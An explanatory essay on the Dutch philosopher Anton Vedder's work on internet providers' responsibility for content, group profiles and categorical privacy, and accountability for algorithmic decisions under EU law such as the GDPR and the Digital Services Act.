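# Anton Vedder on responsibility, accountability and the regulation of new technologies

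## Vedder's career and his early work on responsibility for online information

Anton Vedder is a Dutch philosopher who works on the ethics and law of information technology. Since the 1990s he has written about harms that are hard to describe with familiar moral and legal concepts. For example, when a patient follows bad advice from an anonymous website, or a company treats a customer as a bad risk because of a postal code, it is hard to say who did wrong, or whether anyone did. Vedder usually finds where an accepted concept, such as guilt or privacy, stops fitting the case, and then adjusts the concept. He has done this for internet providers, statistical profiles of groups, algorithms, health data, human enhancement and food safety.

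Vedder wrote his thesis, *The Values of Freedom*, at Utrecht University in 1995. By 2001 he was a senior research fellow in ethics and law at Tilburg University's law faculty, and listed his main interests as moral epistemology (the study of how people can justify moral beliefs), the ethics of information technology, and ethics and globalisation. In 2009 he was still at Tilburg, in its Institute for Law, Technology, and Society. The Belgian research portal's page *Anton Vedder* lists him as a member of the Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP) at KU Leuven from 1 July 2014, with no end date. The author's note to his *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems* (2018) describes him as professor of IT law, a CiTiP board member and director of KU Leuven's master's programme in intellectual property and ICT law in Brussels.

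### Responsibility, liability and accountability

Suppose a hosting company stores a page that one of its customers wrote. On the page, the customer tells people with cancer to give up chemotherapy and buy the customer's herbal mixture instead. A reader follows this advice and dies.

Calling the company *responsible* can mean that it had a duty to do something about the page, or that people may blame it or expect it to repair the harm. *Liability* is narrower, because it is a legal duty to compensate. The company is liable if a court can order it to pay the reader's family. Usually the family would have to show that the company was at fault. Under *strict liability* they would not, and the company would have to pay even if its procedures were sound and nobody there had ever heard of the page.

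According to *Section 230* (2025), a history of the law on online intermediaries, American courts held traditional publishers strictly liable for defamatory statements. A mere conduit, which only passed on other people's statements, was liable only if it had done something wrong, such as knowingly letting a defamatory statement through.

Vedder and his colleague Laurens Naudts later defined *accountability* as being able to give a forum good reasons that explain and justify one's actions, decisions and policies. The forum is whoever has a claim to the explanation, such as a regulator or the family. A company may give a good account of how it handles complaints and still owe compensation. In his earliest articles on providers, Vedder uses the word more loosely, to mean roughly what *responsibility* means here.

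### Why providers might have duties

In *Fading Barriers to Potentially Harmful Information*, Vedder argued that both internet access providers, which connect people to the network, and service providers, which store and pass on what others have written, could be held responsible for the content. He gave three reasons: only providers and the people who put material online can stop it, the internet distributes material on an enormous scale, and it has removed barriers that used to stand between the public and potentially harmful material. Around 2000 many people held the opposite view, because neither kind of provider could check all the content.

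Vedder developed the first ground in *Accountability of Internet Access and Service Providers* (2001). He argues that providers' inability to check everything is largely a technical problem and even more a financial one, so it deserves some weight, but less than people usually give it. Moral philosophers commonly hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Vedder adds that "can" sometimes implies "ought". An agent with the ability and opportunity to prevent considerable harm has a duty to do so if acting would bring no significant risk, cost or burden to the agent. The duty is weightier if nobody else could do the same. People who write harmful pages carry the first responsibility, but when they ignore it, the provider is the only party left who can act.

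The scope of this argument depends on the condition about cost. Taking down the cancer page after a doctor has complained takes the hosting company a few minutes. Reading every page on its servers to find others like it could cost more than the business earns, and Vedder himself says that the obstacle to general checking is mainly money. His principle therefore gives good support to a duty to act on serious harm a provider learns about, but much less to a duty to search for it. He takes no definite position on which duty providers have, since he leaves open exactly how they should fulfil their responsibilities.

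The scale of online information and the loss of barriers to publishing and reading it make the duty more urgent. People once needed a printer or a broadcaster to publish hateful material, and readers had to visit a bookshop or wait for the post. Vedder grants that easy access gives people more equal opportunities in societies where information is a means to welfare. But it can also harm the victims of racist campaigns and people who read myths about AIDS or cancer.

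Vedder considers three objections in *Fading Barriers*. One compares providers with transport companies, which nobody blames for the contents of a parcel. In the 2001 article Vedder prefers a comparison with radio, television and cable networks, which have to observe minimum standards on harm and offence even though many of them transmit material made by others. The comparison is imperfect because a broadcaster can review a limited schedule in advance, while a host receives material from a very large number of customers. It may also support only a duty that depends on fault, since American courts extended the lenient rule for conduits to radio and television, as *Section 230* recounts, and sometimes applied it even to companies that had exercised some editorial discretion.

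Another objection is that the internet is a free zone for expression and experiment. Vedder set out to refute this claim in *Fading Barriers*, but in a footnote to the 2001 article he calls it "in large part defensible" to exempt providers because of conflicting values such as freedom of information and the privacy of authors. He then sets the matter aside. This is the largest gap in his case, because a provider that fears blame for leaving material up but not for taking it down has a reason to remove lawful material too.

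The remaining objection is that companies have no special expertise in social and moral questions. Its best-known source is the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Vedder replies that Friedman meant to exclude only good works, such as paying for schools, because he thought such spending needed democratic control. Friedman still expected companies to avoid and prevent harm. Vedder adds that recognising a clear case of harm or offence takes little expertise, and that unclear cases are no reason to ignore the clear ones. If a company profits from exposing people to harm, that is one more reason to hold it responsible. Vedder had already discussed the social responsibilities of private organisations in a 1997 essay on privacy.

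### Borrowing strict liability for ethics

Even if providers have duties, blaming them for failing in those duties requires a further step. Vedder reconstructs the ordinary view of blame as having three conditions. The agent must have contributed causally to the outcome, although the contribution may be indirect and need not have been necessary for the harm. The agent must have acted intentionally, in a weak sense that does not require wishing to cause the harm. And the agent must have had a duty, at the time of the act, not to do it. Vedder's wording of the second condition is odd because it requires only that the agent did not act in "voluntary ignorance", which would excuse a provider that deliberately never looks. The argument makes better sense if the excuse is involuntary ignorance, meaning that the agent could not have known.

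Providers meet these conditions only weakly. The hosting company contributed to the reader's death, but only by keeping a server running, as it does for thousands of harmless pages. Perhaps none of its staff knew about the harmful one. The company is also an organisation rather than a person, and it depends on other providers. Blame in its usual sense is a judgement on a wrongdoer's identity and character, and a hosting company has little character to judge.

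The law has strict liability for such situations, and Vedder proposes that ethics adopt something similar. One could then say, without first establishing that anyone at the company was guilty, that it ought to make amends and change its procedures. The aim would be to prevent harm or compensate for it. Organisations learn from being held responsible, and the prospect of it deters carelessness.

Vedder wants to adopt only part of the legal category of strict liability. In his description, strict liability can do without proof of a causal link, but the moral version should keep the causal condition so that responsibility falls on those who contributed to the harm. This contrast is legally doubtful, because strict liability normally drops the requirement of fault and keeps that of causation. Under EU rules on defective products, for example, an injured person ordinarily has to prove that the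 defect caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. Vedder's proposal differs from strict liability because, he says, it does not completely abandon the condition of intention. If so, a provider that could not have known about the cancer page still has an excuse, and his position is closer to the fault-based rule for conduits than to strict liability.

Even this milder category would require changes in moral theory. Philosophers would have to accept that an organisation can bear a responsibility that cannot be divided among its members. Vedder thinks they should, because people routinely treat organisations this way in law and ordinary speech, and organisations change their behaviour in response. Philosophers would also have to weaken the link between blame and guilt, which raises the objection he takes most seriously. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, which centres on the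 autonomy and dignity of individual persons, to blame someone is to take that person seriously as a moral agent. Blaming a company because the results will be good looks unfair in this tradition, because it seems to use blame as a tool. The proposal fits better with consequentialist theories, which judge actions and practices by their results.

Vedder tries to reconcile the two with three arguments. First, responsibility still concerns what this particular organisation did, because the causal condition remains. Second, results already matter in the ordinary view, since the degree of causation and intention that blame requires varies with the kind and size of the harm. Third, most people, when asked why it matters to assign blame correctly, mention deterrence, learning or the needs of victims. The second argument is the strongest, because it shows that even guilt-centred blame depends partly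 on what is at stake. The third is weaker, because people may value a practice for its effects and still insist that it must never fall on the innocent, as they do with criminal punishment.

Vedder's thesis is conditional: if providers have moral responsibilities for other people's content, these resemble strict liability. He declines to defend a clear yes or no on whether providers deserve blame or owe compensation, although he says outright that they have weighty duties to prevent harm. He is arguing against the American philosopher Deborah Johnson, whose comments he acknowledges at the end of the article. Johnson had also thought strict liability the right concept for organisations of this type, but she regarded it as purely legal and opposed its use because it threatened freedom of information. Vedder agrees with her about many specific cases but rejects her general conclusion and the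 sharp separation of law from morality behind it. Johnson's worry had a precedent in American law. According to *Section 230*, the Supreme Court had already recognised in the era of radio and television that strict liability for defamation would leave publishers struggling with large volumes of content and would deprive the public of protected speech.

### Reliability, trust and credibility

Vedder's claim that clear cases need little expertise holds for racist abuse. It is less convincing for the cancer page, because an employee of a hosting company may be no better than the reader at telling bad medicine from good. Vedder took up this difficulty the same year in *Misinformation Through the Internet* (2001), his chapter in *Ethics and the Internet*, a volume he also edited. He starts from the fact that people looking for information often cannot judge it on its merits.

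He distinguishes two kinds of test. *Primary epistemic criteria* concern the quality of the information, and he takes four groups of them from earlier work by L. Berti and D. Graveleau:

- intrinsic quality, such as consistency, accuracy and agreement with observations;
- contextual quality, such as completeness and agreement with the latest observations;
- management and presentation, such as how accessible, secure and easy to interpret the information is;
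- relative quality, such as how applicable it is for the user and how it compares with similar information.

*Secondary epistemic criteria* concern the authority, trustworthiness and credibility of the people or organisations behind the information. A reader who cannot evaluate a medical claim can still check whether its author works at a reputable university. Such judgements depend on recognition procedures, traditions and institutions that developed slowly.

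Vedder argues that these secondary criteria often fail online. Authors may be anonymous or have only a virtual identity. Librarians and specialist publishers no longer stand between authors and readers, and, as he observed in 2001, "intelligent systems" increasingly influence what people find. Readers may also come across sources from countries whose institutions they do not know.

Vedder and the American philosopher Robert Wachbroit revised this scheme in *Reliability of information on the internet* (2003), which distinguishes *content criteria* from *pedigree criteria* of reliability. The new pair resembles the old one, but accessibility and usability, which the 2001 list mixed in with the other tests of reliability, are now separate matters. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2009), which Vedder wrote with the legal scholar Bart Custers, gives the fullest definitions. Content criteria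 depend on the information itself and include logical criteria and the criteria of evidence that mostly belong to experts. Pedigree criteria relate to the authority, established legitimacy and credibility of the source or intermediary, and institutions that confer credibility establish them. Vedder and Custers stress that experts rely on pedigree too.

The separation matters because reliable, accessible information may still be unusable for a particular reader. For example, a woman with an irregular heartbeat finds a free journal article about a heart drug. It passes the test of content because the data support its conclusions, and the test of pedigree because the journal is respected and the authors work at a teaching hospital. But they wrote for cardiologists, who already know that the drug is dangerous for someone with her kidney disease, so they left out that warning. She orders the drug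 from abroad and becomes seriously ill. Vedder (2005) was concerned with this kind of risk in *Expert knowledge for non‐experts*: people praise the internet for making expert knowledge available to everyone, but experts did not adapt that knowledge for everyone, and lay readers who act on it may misunderstand it.

In 2002 Vedder held in-depth interviews with Dutch patients, physicians and suppliers of online content to learn how they judged the reliability of online medical information, what harm they had experienced and which remedies they favoured. He described the plan in *What people think about the reliability of medical information on the Internet*. Some years later, Vedder and Custers reviewed earlier research and concluded that many problems with online information arise because readers misperceive its reliability or fail to perceive it at all. A reader may believe a quack, or may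 dismiss a good source because nothing marks it as good. Removing false pages helps only with the first mistake.

The remedies Vedder proposed in 2001 address how people perceive online information. One is for teachers and others to train people to keep a critical distance from what they read. Another is to build online equivalents of the old institutions that conferred credibility. This requires visible indicators of who stands behind a page, real institutions to back the indicators, and enough public acceptance for people to rely on them. He mentions notaries and accountants as possible trusted third parties, certification and accreditation schemes, and Dutch public broadcasters that had begun to offer internet access with links they had approved. Each remedy has drawbacks. Limits on anonymous publication would reduce privacy and free speech, critical training can turn into paternalism,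 and people will ignore a worldwide system that offends their convictions. A mark of credibility that is easy to copy also makes misplaced trust worse. Vedder and Custers point to phishing e-mails that copy a bank's messages exactly, and they therefore call for ways to identify and authenticate those who supply content.

Vedder and Custers apply the principle that "can implies ought" to everyone involved with a technology, so that being able to act creates a duty to act. The duty to identify a problem goes with expertise, and the duty to respond goes with power. An engineer who discovers a risk may therefore have to report it, while a campaigning organisation is better placed to act on it. Duties may overlap, and nobody is excused from a duty because others share it. Vedder and Custers regard this overlap as an advantage because it leaves no gaps, but it does not settle who must act first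 or who is accountable if everyone waits.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets out the legal responsibilities of online intermediaries without making them strictly liable. A host is not liable for a customer's illegal content if it does not know about it and acts quickly once it does, and governments may not oblige hosts to monitor everything. Hosts must, however, let people report illegal content and must give reasons when they remove something. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to public health, and face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties grow with capacity and knowledge, which is close to what Vedder's principle supports if its condition about cost is taken seriously. The scope differs, because he had harm and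 offence in mind, while the duty to act on notices covers only illegal content. If the cancer page is false but lawful, only the largest platforms need to consider it, as part of a general risk. The Act also covers the signs readers use to judge a source. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue "verified" mark without a meaningful check of who ran the account.

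## Group profiles and the harm that privacy law misses

The internet providers in Vedder's early articles passed on what other people had written. Health insurers raised a different problem because they could produce new information about their own customers. In the mid-1990s, about 60% of the Dutch population had social health insurance and the rest had private insurance. *Privatization, Information Technology and Privacy* (Vedder, 1997) described how the government was making the organisations that ran the social scheme behave more like companies. They now carried part of the financial risk, competed with each other, and could found or join private companies that sold supplementary health, life and disability insurance. Although these companies were formally separate from the social insurer, they shared its directors and most of its staff, and customers saw a single organisation.

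The social insurers held files on their clients' addresses, incomes, children, employers and medical care. Privacy law barred them from using these files for marketing as long as the files identified people. But an insurer could combine the records, remove the names and calculate figures for each street or postal code. The result is a *group profile*, a set of characteristics attributed to people who share some property. In the 1990s computer scientists named the search for unknown patterns in large datasets *knowledge discovery in databases* (KDD). This search is now mostly done with machine learning.

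Vedder listed four uses for such profiles. An insurer could fit its cover and premiums to the medical needs it expected. It could send attractive offers only to streets whose residents had good health prospects. It could refuse applicants from unhealthy postal codes without giving a reason, because the Dutch duty to accept applicants did not extend to supplementary, life or disability insurance. Or it could sell the profiles, for example to employers or other insurers. As far as Vedder knew, nobody had yet refused applicants or sold profiles in this way, so his argument concerned what the technology made possible rather than documented harm.

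### Properties of groups and properties of people

Vedder (1998), in *Het einde van de individualiteit?* ("The end of individuality?"), compared a group profile to a sentence, with the group as its subject and the property as its predicate. A property is *distributive* if every member of the group has it individually. For example, all the employees of a supermarket may have received a bonus of 250 guilders last year. A *non-distributive* property is true of the group, and of its members only as members. Averages, chances and comparisons with other groups are non-distributive. An example is a raised risk of lung disease among the same employees. The difference is often unclear in ordinary language. "The breadwinners here earn more than those across the road" may mean that every one of them does, or only that they do as a group.

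Vedder gave another example in 2018. Suppose data analysis shows that people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier have, on average, a relatively high risk of an incurable fatal disease. Mary owns both. If the high risk is a distributive property, she has it whatever she does with the car or the dog. If it is non-distributive, someone who judges her as a member of the group can truthfully call her high-risk, while someone who judges her individually can truthfully say that her health prospects are excellent. She may also no longer count as high-risk once she sells the car or gives away the dog.

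Suppose that 1,000 people live in a postal code and that 3% of them will develop a certain disease, compared with 1% of the national population. If each case costs an insurer €10,000, the expected cost is €300 for a resident and €100 for an average person. The insurer therefore has a good commercial reason to refuse everyone who lives there. It would avoid 30 expensive customers but also turn away 970 people who will not get the disease. Better statistics about the postal code as a whole would not help those 970 people, because the profile is already accurate.

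The same 3% can arise in different ways. Polluted air may give every resident a 3% chance of falling ill, or 60 residents may have a hereditary condition that gives them a 50% chance while the other 940 have no risk. An insurer that treats every resident as having a raised risk is right in the first case but wrong about 940 people in the second. Vedder's test counts both cases as non-distributive because both involve chances, but his complaint that people suffer for properties they do not have fits only the hereditary case. The example of Mary also makes the contrast look sharper than it is. A doctor who calls her healthy also relies on statistics about people with her age and blood pressure. Blood pressure is a better basis for judging her than a terrier because it has a known connection with disease.

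### Why the existing concepts do not fit

Vedder thought that equality of opportunity captured part of what is wrong with the refusals. But people usually appeal to it when someone suffers for an involuntary trait, such as skin colour or poor health, whereas a healthy resident of an unhealthy postal code suffers for a trait she does not have. Equality of opportunity also does not explain why someone might object to making and spreading profiles before anyone has used them to select applicants.

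Privacy seems to fit better, since the profiles come from information about health, income and family life. But the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 covered only *personal data*, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It gave people the right to see and correct their data, to learn who had received them and to object to their use. These rights lose their meaning once the data are a statistic about a whole street. Vedder found the same focus on identifiable individuals, mostly unstated, in philosophical theories of privacy.

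He also rejected a collective right to privacy. People who believe in collective rights often treat the group as something like a moral agent, organised enough to exercise its rights or appoint someone to do so. The residents of a postal code have no such organisation and no special loyalty to each other, and most do not know that anyone has grouped them.

Vedder therefore proposed the concept of *categorical privacy*, which he then spelled "categorial". It concerns information that meets two conditions:

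- the information originally came from the personal sphere of individuals, but after statistical processing it identifies groups instead of particular people;
- when someone attaches it to a group and discloses it, it is apt to harm the members in the way that information about an identified individual would harm that individual.

A finding that residents of one street drink more tea than those of another meets only the condition about origin, while a finding that they have a high rate of HIV infection meets both. Categorical privacy concerns information about groups, but it protects individuals and rests on the same values as ordinary privacy, such as people's control over how they present themselves. Vedder compared infringements of categorical privacy to stereotyping.

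Consent cannot protect categorical privacy as it protects ordinary privacy. The group has no way to decide together, and one person's refusal does not stop the profile. If 50 of the 1,000 residents in the invented example withhold their records, the insurer can calculate the risk from the other 950 and apply the slightly less reliable result to everyone, including the 50 who refused. In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, the economist Maximilian Kasy calls the effects of one person's data on others "data externalities". He argues that, because of these effects, protecting individual privacy and governing data collectively are different recommendations.

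Widening the concept of privacy also has a drawback. Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, criticise privacy scholars for no longer trying to distinguish privacy violations from other harms, so that the field now includes everything from consumer manipulation to algorithmic bias. Vedder's definition is partly open to this criticism, because it relies on a resemblance to privacy harms without specifying which harms count. In 1998, though, he wrote that the term mattered less than agreeing that privacy also covers information that people derive from personal data and then apply to individuals as if it were personal.

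### Deindividualization and social justice

Vedder divided the effects of profiling into material and immaterial ones. The material effects include losing access to insurance, credit or work, or never hearing of an offer. Someone who always pays on time may be refused a loan because the neighbours pay late. Vedder called this brute bad luck. Other people have the dumb luck to belong to a favourable group, but he expected them to be fewer, because an applicant who passes the group test may still fail an individual check. The selection can also be hard to notice. If data mining linked types of car to health prospects, a life insurer could ask applicants only what car they owned.

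The main immaterial effect is what Vedder in 1999 called *deindividualization*, a tendency to judge and treat people by group characteristics instead of their own characteristics and merits. Statistical profiles increasingly represent people, who have little say in what those profiles contain. He warned that KDD could thereby undermine the individualism of mainstream morality, which starts from individual persons and holds that each deserves to be treated as an individual. Profiles can also stigmatise a group if sensitive findings about it become common knowledge.

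Vedder considered the objection that none of this was new. People have always generalised about groups, and Dutch insurers had long based some premiums on burglary rates in regions of three or four provinces without anyone complaining. He replied that the scale had changed. Profiles had become much easier to make, covered more kinds of data and could now describe a single postal code. He added that they had become more accurate, which strengthens his complaint about justice but weakens the one about individuality. An insurer that could pick out the 60 residents with the hereditary condition would stop misjudging the other 940, but it would then refuse insurance to the people most likely to need it.

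This is a good reason to accept Vedder's call for principles other than privacy. He wanted the debate to include equality of opportunity and the minimum provision that every citizen should be able to obtain. A government guided by these principles could ban certain uses of profiles, stop insurers from selecting on health, or reconsider the market reforms that made selection attractive. The Netherlands later ended selection in basic health insurance. Since 2006, insurers have had to accept every applicant and may not charge sick people more. A public fund compensates them for customers with high expected costs, which it estimates partly from group characteristics such as age and region. The statistics that Vedder feared insurers would use to exclude people therefore help keep them insured. Supplementary insurers may still refuse applicants.

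### Unwanted knowledge

A profile can also harm someone who has not been refused insurance. In Vedder's 2018 example, Mary reads in a journal about the disease risk of people who own a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell. She owns both, and is frightened. Since predictive medical testing spread in the 1980s, patient law in many countries has given people a right not to know unintended findings from tests. Vedder asked whether people should have similar protection against what data analysis reveals about their groups, and left the question open.

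The medical right is hard to apply to journal articles. A doctor can ask a patient beforehand which results she wants to hear, but editors cannot ask readers without telling them what the finding is about. Suppressing the article would also keep the information from people who want it. If the risk is non-distributive, Mary may have little to fear, so explaining what the average means for her could help more than withholding the finding.

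### Why reputation does not discipline the firm

In his 1997 paper, Vedder argued that a common reply to Friedman's view of business fails for group profiles. The reply is that companies have to take on wider responsibilities anyway, because customers who disapprove of their conduct will protest or leave. But a woman who is refused disability insurance does not know that her postal code caused the refusal, so she has nothing to protest against. Friedman's own standard, that companies should keep to the law and ethical custom, gives no guidance either, because neither law nor custom had a concept for this wrong.

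Vedder concluded that the insurers themselves must examine their conduct, develop some sensitivity to its social effects and be as open as possible about it, because only they have an overview of what they do with the files. He later generalised this reasoning in his principle that "can" sometimes implies "ought". Insurers have little motive to carry out such a review, since the practice makes them money and nobody outside can see it. Vedder admitted this and answered that people would have to stop thinking of profit and survival as the only goals of business, which is more a hope than a way to bring the review about. In 1998 he added that the public and the legislature must take part in the evaluation.

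### Rights for groups or limits on prediction

The data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2017 that a group itself should have a right to privacy, which is close to an idea Vedder had rejected. He was concerned with *ad hoc groups*, such as dog owners in Wales aged 38 to 40 who exercise regularly. An algorithm assembles such a group for some purpose and may soon dissolve it. Mittelstadt follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that information about a person partly makes up that person's identity. On this view, adding to someone's identity without consent is wrong even if nothing bad follows. Mittelstadt extends this to groups. Because the members share the traits that define the group, what one member does affects the others. If one defaults on a loan, lenders may regard all of them as worse risks.

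Mittelstadt agrees with Vedder that ad hoc groups cannot act and that their members mostly do not know the groups exist. But he argues that a group can have rights without being an agent, as long as it is an object of moral concern with interests of its own. Others could then protect those interests, much as a class action in American law represents people who have never met. His account explains better than Vedder's why producing a profile might be wrong even if it could never harm anyone.

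Vedder could answer that such a group has no clear interest to protect. In the invented postal code, the 940 residents without the hereditary condition would gain from a finer profile that set them apart, while the 60 who have it are better off with a profile that doesn't distinguish them. A representative of the group would have to favor one set of residents over the other. The right would also make epidemiology a breach that needs special justification, whereas Vedder was willing to allow health profiles for research and ban them for commercial purposes. Mittelstadt calls his conclusion tentative. He says that if groups cannot hold rights, the protection would have to rest on individual rights or on a duty of those who process the data, which is close to Vedder's position.

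In *Predictive privacy*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff examines machine learning models that estimate facts about individuals. If a small share of Facebook's users state their sexual orientation, the company can train a model on those users' "likes" and then estimate the orientation of everyone else, including people who chose not to reveal it. Mühlhoff argued in 2023 that someone's *predictive privacy* is violated when others predict personal information about them without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction need not be correct. Inferring something about one person from a population statistic is always a bet, and he objects to treating people unequally on the basis of such bets even when they usually succeed.

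This challenges Vedder's 1997 definition, which requires information that identifies a group. A model that combines thousands of details may give Mary a score without placing her in any group that a person could name. Vedder's broader 1998 wording deals with this better because it covers any information that people extract from personal data and then apply to individuals. Mittelstadt's work suggests another answer, that everyone a company treats the same way because of a prediction forms a group at that moment, even if nobody can describe the group in any other way.

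The two philosophers disagree more deeply about when to intervene. Mühlhoff also defines predictive privacy as the protection of the community against the predictive power of large data processors, and he wants rules that apply before a company uses a model on anyone. Vedder considered banning the production of some profiles, which he compared to banning the making of axes as well as axe attacks. But he feared that production would be extremely hard to stop and thought it might be better to focus on particular uses. Mühlhoff's approach has become more attractive since then, because a company can apply a finished model to millions of people at almost no extra cost. However, it would also restrict models whose uses are harmless, unless regulators can tell in advance which ones are dangerous.

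### Where personal data end in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, still focuses on identifiable people. In his 2018 essay, Vedder accepted that even a non-distributive profile becomes personal data once someone applies it to an identifiable person. If an insurer writes "high risk" in Mary's file because of her postal code, she can ask to see the entry. Her right to correct it may not help her much, because the postal code and the average are both correct. Mühlhoff quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and Mittelstadt, who call inferences "economy class" personal data because people's rights over them are much weaker. These rights do not help against a profile that nobody has yet applied, or when an insurer leaves a street off its mailing list.

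Mühlhoff says that companies may use anonymised data freely, but the law puts some limits on producing it. Removing names from medical files counts as processing personal data and needs a legal basis. The GDPR makes it easier to reuse data for statistics, but recital 162, an explanatory passage, states that nobody should use the results to support decisions about particular people. An insurer that made a profile to refuse applicants could hardly rely on the rule on statistics.

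In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice clarified what counts as personal data in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the commenters that Deloitte might receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected. The Court held that personal opinions relate to the people who express them, but that coded data may fall outside data protection law for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to inform them about possible recipients when it collected the comments. An analytics company that receives coded medical files may thus be able to build postal code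 profiles without following the GDPR, although the insurer that sends the files must still follow it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a package to cut companies' compliance costs. In October 2026 *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reported that member state governments preferred to keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. They then had to negotiate with the European Parliament, and on 17 November *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned. The Court's ruling applies in the meantime. Under either definition, personal data must relate to an identifiable person, so a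 profile of a postal code would remain outside the GDPR until someone used it on a resident.

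## Accountability for algorithms beyond data protection and transparency

Once a company applies a profile to an identifiable person, the GDPR gives that person certain rights. In *Accountability for the Use of Algorithms in a Big Data Environment* (2017), Vedder and the legal scholar Laurens Naudts, then his colleague at Leuven, concluded that these rights do not make the company answer properly for what its algorithm does.

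Suppose that Lena applies online for a loan of €5,000. Her bank passes the application to a credit agency, which gives her a score of 41 out of 100, and the bank refuses anyone below 50. The agency's algorithm has taken into account how she typed while filling in the form, a possibility that Naudts and Vedder (2025) raise in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*. Lena has never missed a payment, but 8% of earlier borrowers who typed as slowly as she did failed to repay, compared with 4% of all borrowers.

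To be accountable in Vedder and Naudts's sense, the bank must explain how it reached the refusal and justify using typing speed as a reason to refuse someone a loan. The forum it answers to may be hypothetical, so the bank can lack accountability even if Lena never complains.

### Technical and contextual complexity

Some of the obstacles to a good account are technical. Most people cannot read code, and experts who can may still fail to predict what a program will do with a large dataset. Some algorithms use random numbers, which makes their results harder to predict. Lenders may also use an *ensemble*, which combines the results of several algorithms, so that no single set of rules explains the score. A decision may also depend on results from several organisations. If the agency bought an estimate of Lena's income from a data broker, it can explain what it did with the estimate but not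 how the broker arrived at it, and the bank may know only that her score of 41 is below 50.

Other obstacles come from the context in which people use an algorithm. Every algorithm has a purpose that reflects somebody's values. A lender that wants to minimise defaults will accept turning away many reliable borrowers, yet the resulting score looks like a plain fact. Algorithms also sort people into what Vedder and Naudts call random groups, which nobody would otherwise recognise. Lena does not know that she belongs to a group of slow typists, and the group's 8% default rate is a non-distributive property, true of her only as a member. Vedder and Naudts hesitantly add trade secrets to these obstacles. Secrecy does not make the algorithm itself harder to understand, and a legislator can limit it because it is a company's choice.

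### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR makes the *data controller*, the party that decides why and how to process personal data, responsible for following the rules and for being able to show that it does. In the example, the agency and the bank are both controllers, so they have to adopt internal policies, train their staff and build data protection into their systems. Vedder and Naudts object that this duty covers only personal data, so group profiles may escape it. Lena's data are clearly personal, but the agency can show that it stored her keystrokes securely without defending their use in judging borrowers. The GDPR requires fair processing but does not define fairness.

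Controllers must also keep records of their purposes, the categories of people and data involved, and the recipients of the data. A supervisory authority can ask to see these records. An inspector might learn from the agency's records that it collects data on typing, but not that these data were the reason Lena didn't get the loan.

The *data protection impact assessment* is a stronger instrument. A controller must carry one out before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights, which includes extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about them. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and planned safeguards. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the authority before starting. Vedder and Naudts regard these assessments as a useful first step. But accountability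 usually comes after the event, and the agency may discover only after a year of use which applicants its model excludes. Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether excluding them is unfair, since a scoring algorithm is meant to differentiate between people.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that significantly affects them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When a controller relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

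Vedder and Naudts find several weaknesses in this right. If a bank employee approves each refusal, the decision may no longer be "solely" automated. The employee may also be reluctant to overrule a number that looks objective. To contest the score, Lena needs to understand it, and even the agency may not be able to explain it to her. She would have to do this for every automated decision about her, and few people have the time. The right also doesn't help people who are affected by a profile but whose data the company never collected.

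The GDPR's transparency rules require a controller to disclose its purposes and the data it uses. For automated decisions under Article 22, it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 it was unclear whether this meant the mathematics or the substantive reasons for a decision, and a controller could apparently comply without revealing which factor had counted most. Vedder and Naudts nevertheless think other scholars were too pessimistic when they treated trade secrets and unintelligible code as nearly insurmountable obstacles, since a company can at least disclose what an algorithm is for and what consequences it expects.

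In his 2018 essay, Vedder describes transparency as only the beginning of an answer. Suppose the agency tells Lena that her typing speed lowered her score by 12 points, and that she would otherwise have scored 53. Even with this explanation, she can ask whether typing speed is a good reason to refuse a loan. Further disclosure about the algorithm would not answer that question, because the answer depends on what lenders owe applicants.

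### Unfair differentiation

Discrimination law mostly covers listed grounds, such as sex, race and religion, in listed areas of life, such as employment and education. Lena might have a claim of indirect discrimination if slow typists are mostly immigrants writing in a second language, but she has none if slow typing is all they have in common. Vedder and Naudts therefore propose the broader notion of *unfair differentiation*, which includes unjustified unequal treatment on grounds that the law does not list. They accept that algorithms may also help, since better data may allow fairer distinctions.

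Their 2025 chapter examines the common idea that a procedure is fair if it is not arbitrary. A decision can be arbitrary because it was unpredictable, no rule constrained it or it had no rational ground. Lena's refusal could pass all three tests. The agency could announce the effect of typing speed in advance, apply it to everyone alike and prove that slow typists default more often. Data analysis can make almost any attribute look relevant, so Naudts and Vedder argue that one must also consider the disadvantage a decision causes.

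They distinguish two ways of doing this. *Distributive* theories of justice, such as John Rawls's, are about who gets goods like income and opportunities. *Relational* theories, for which they draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, are about how people and institutions treat each other. On a relational view, the bank may wrong Lena by judging her as a typical slow typist and giving her no say, even if another lender gives her the same loan the next day. Naudts's work has moved toward the relational view. In 2017 he assessed algorithmic decisions using luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off through sheer bad luck, and he later applied Young's account of oppression to data-driven technology.

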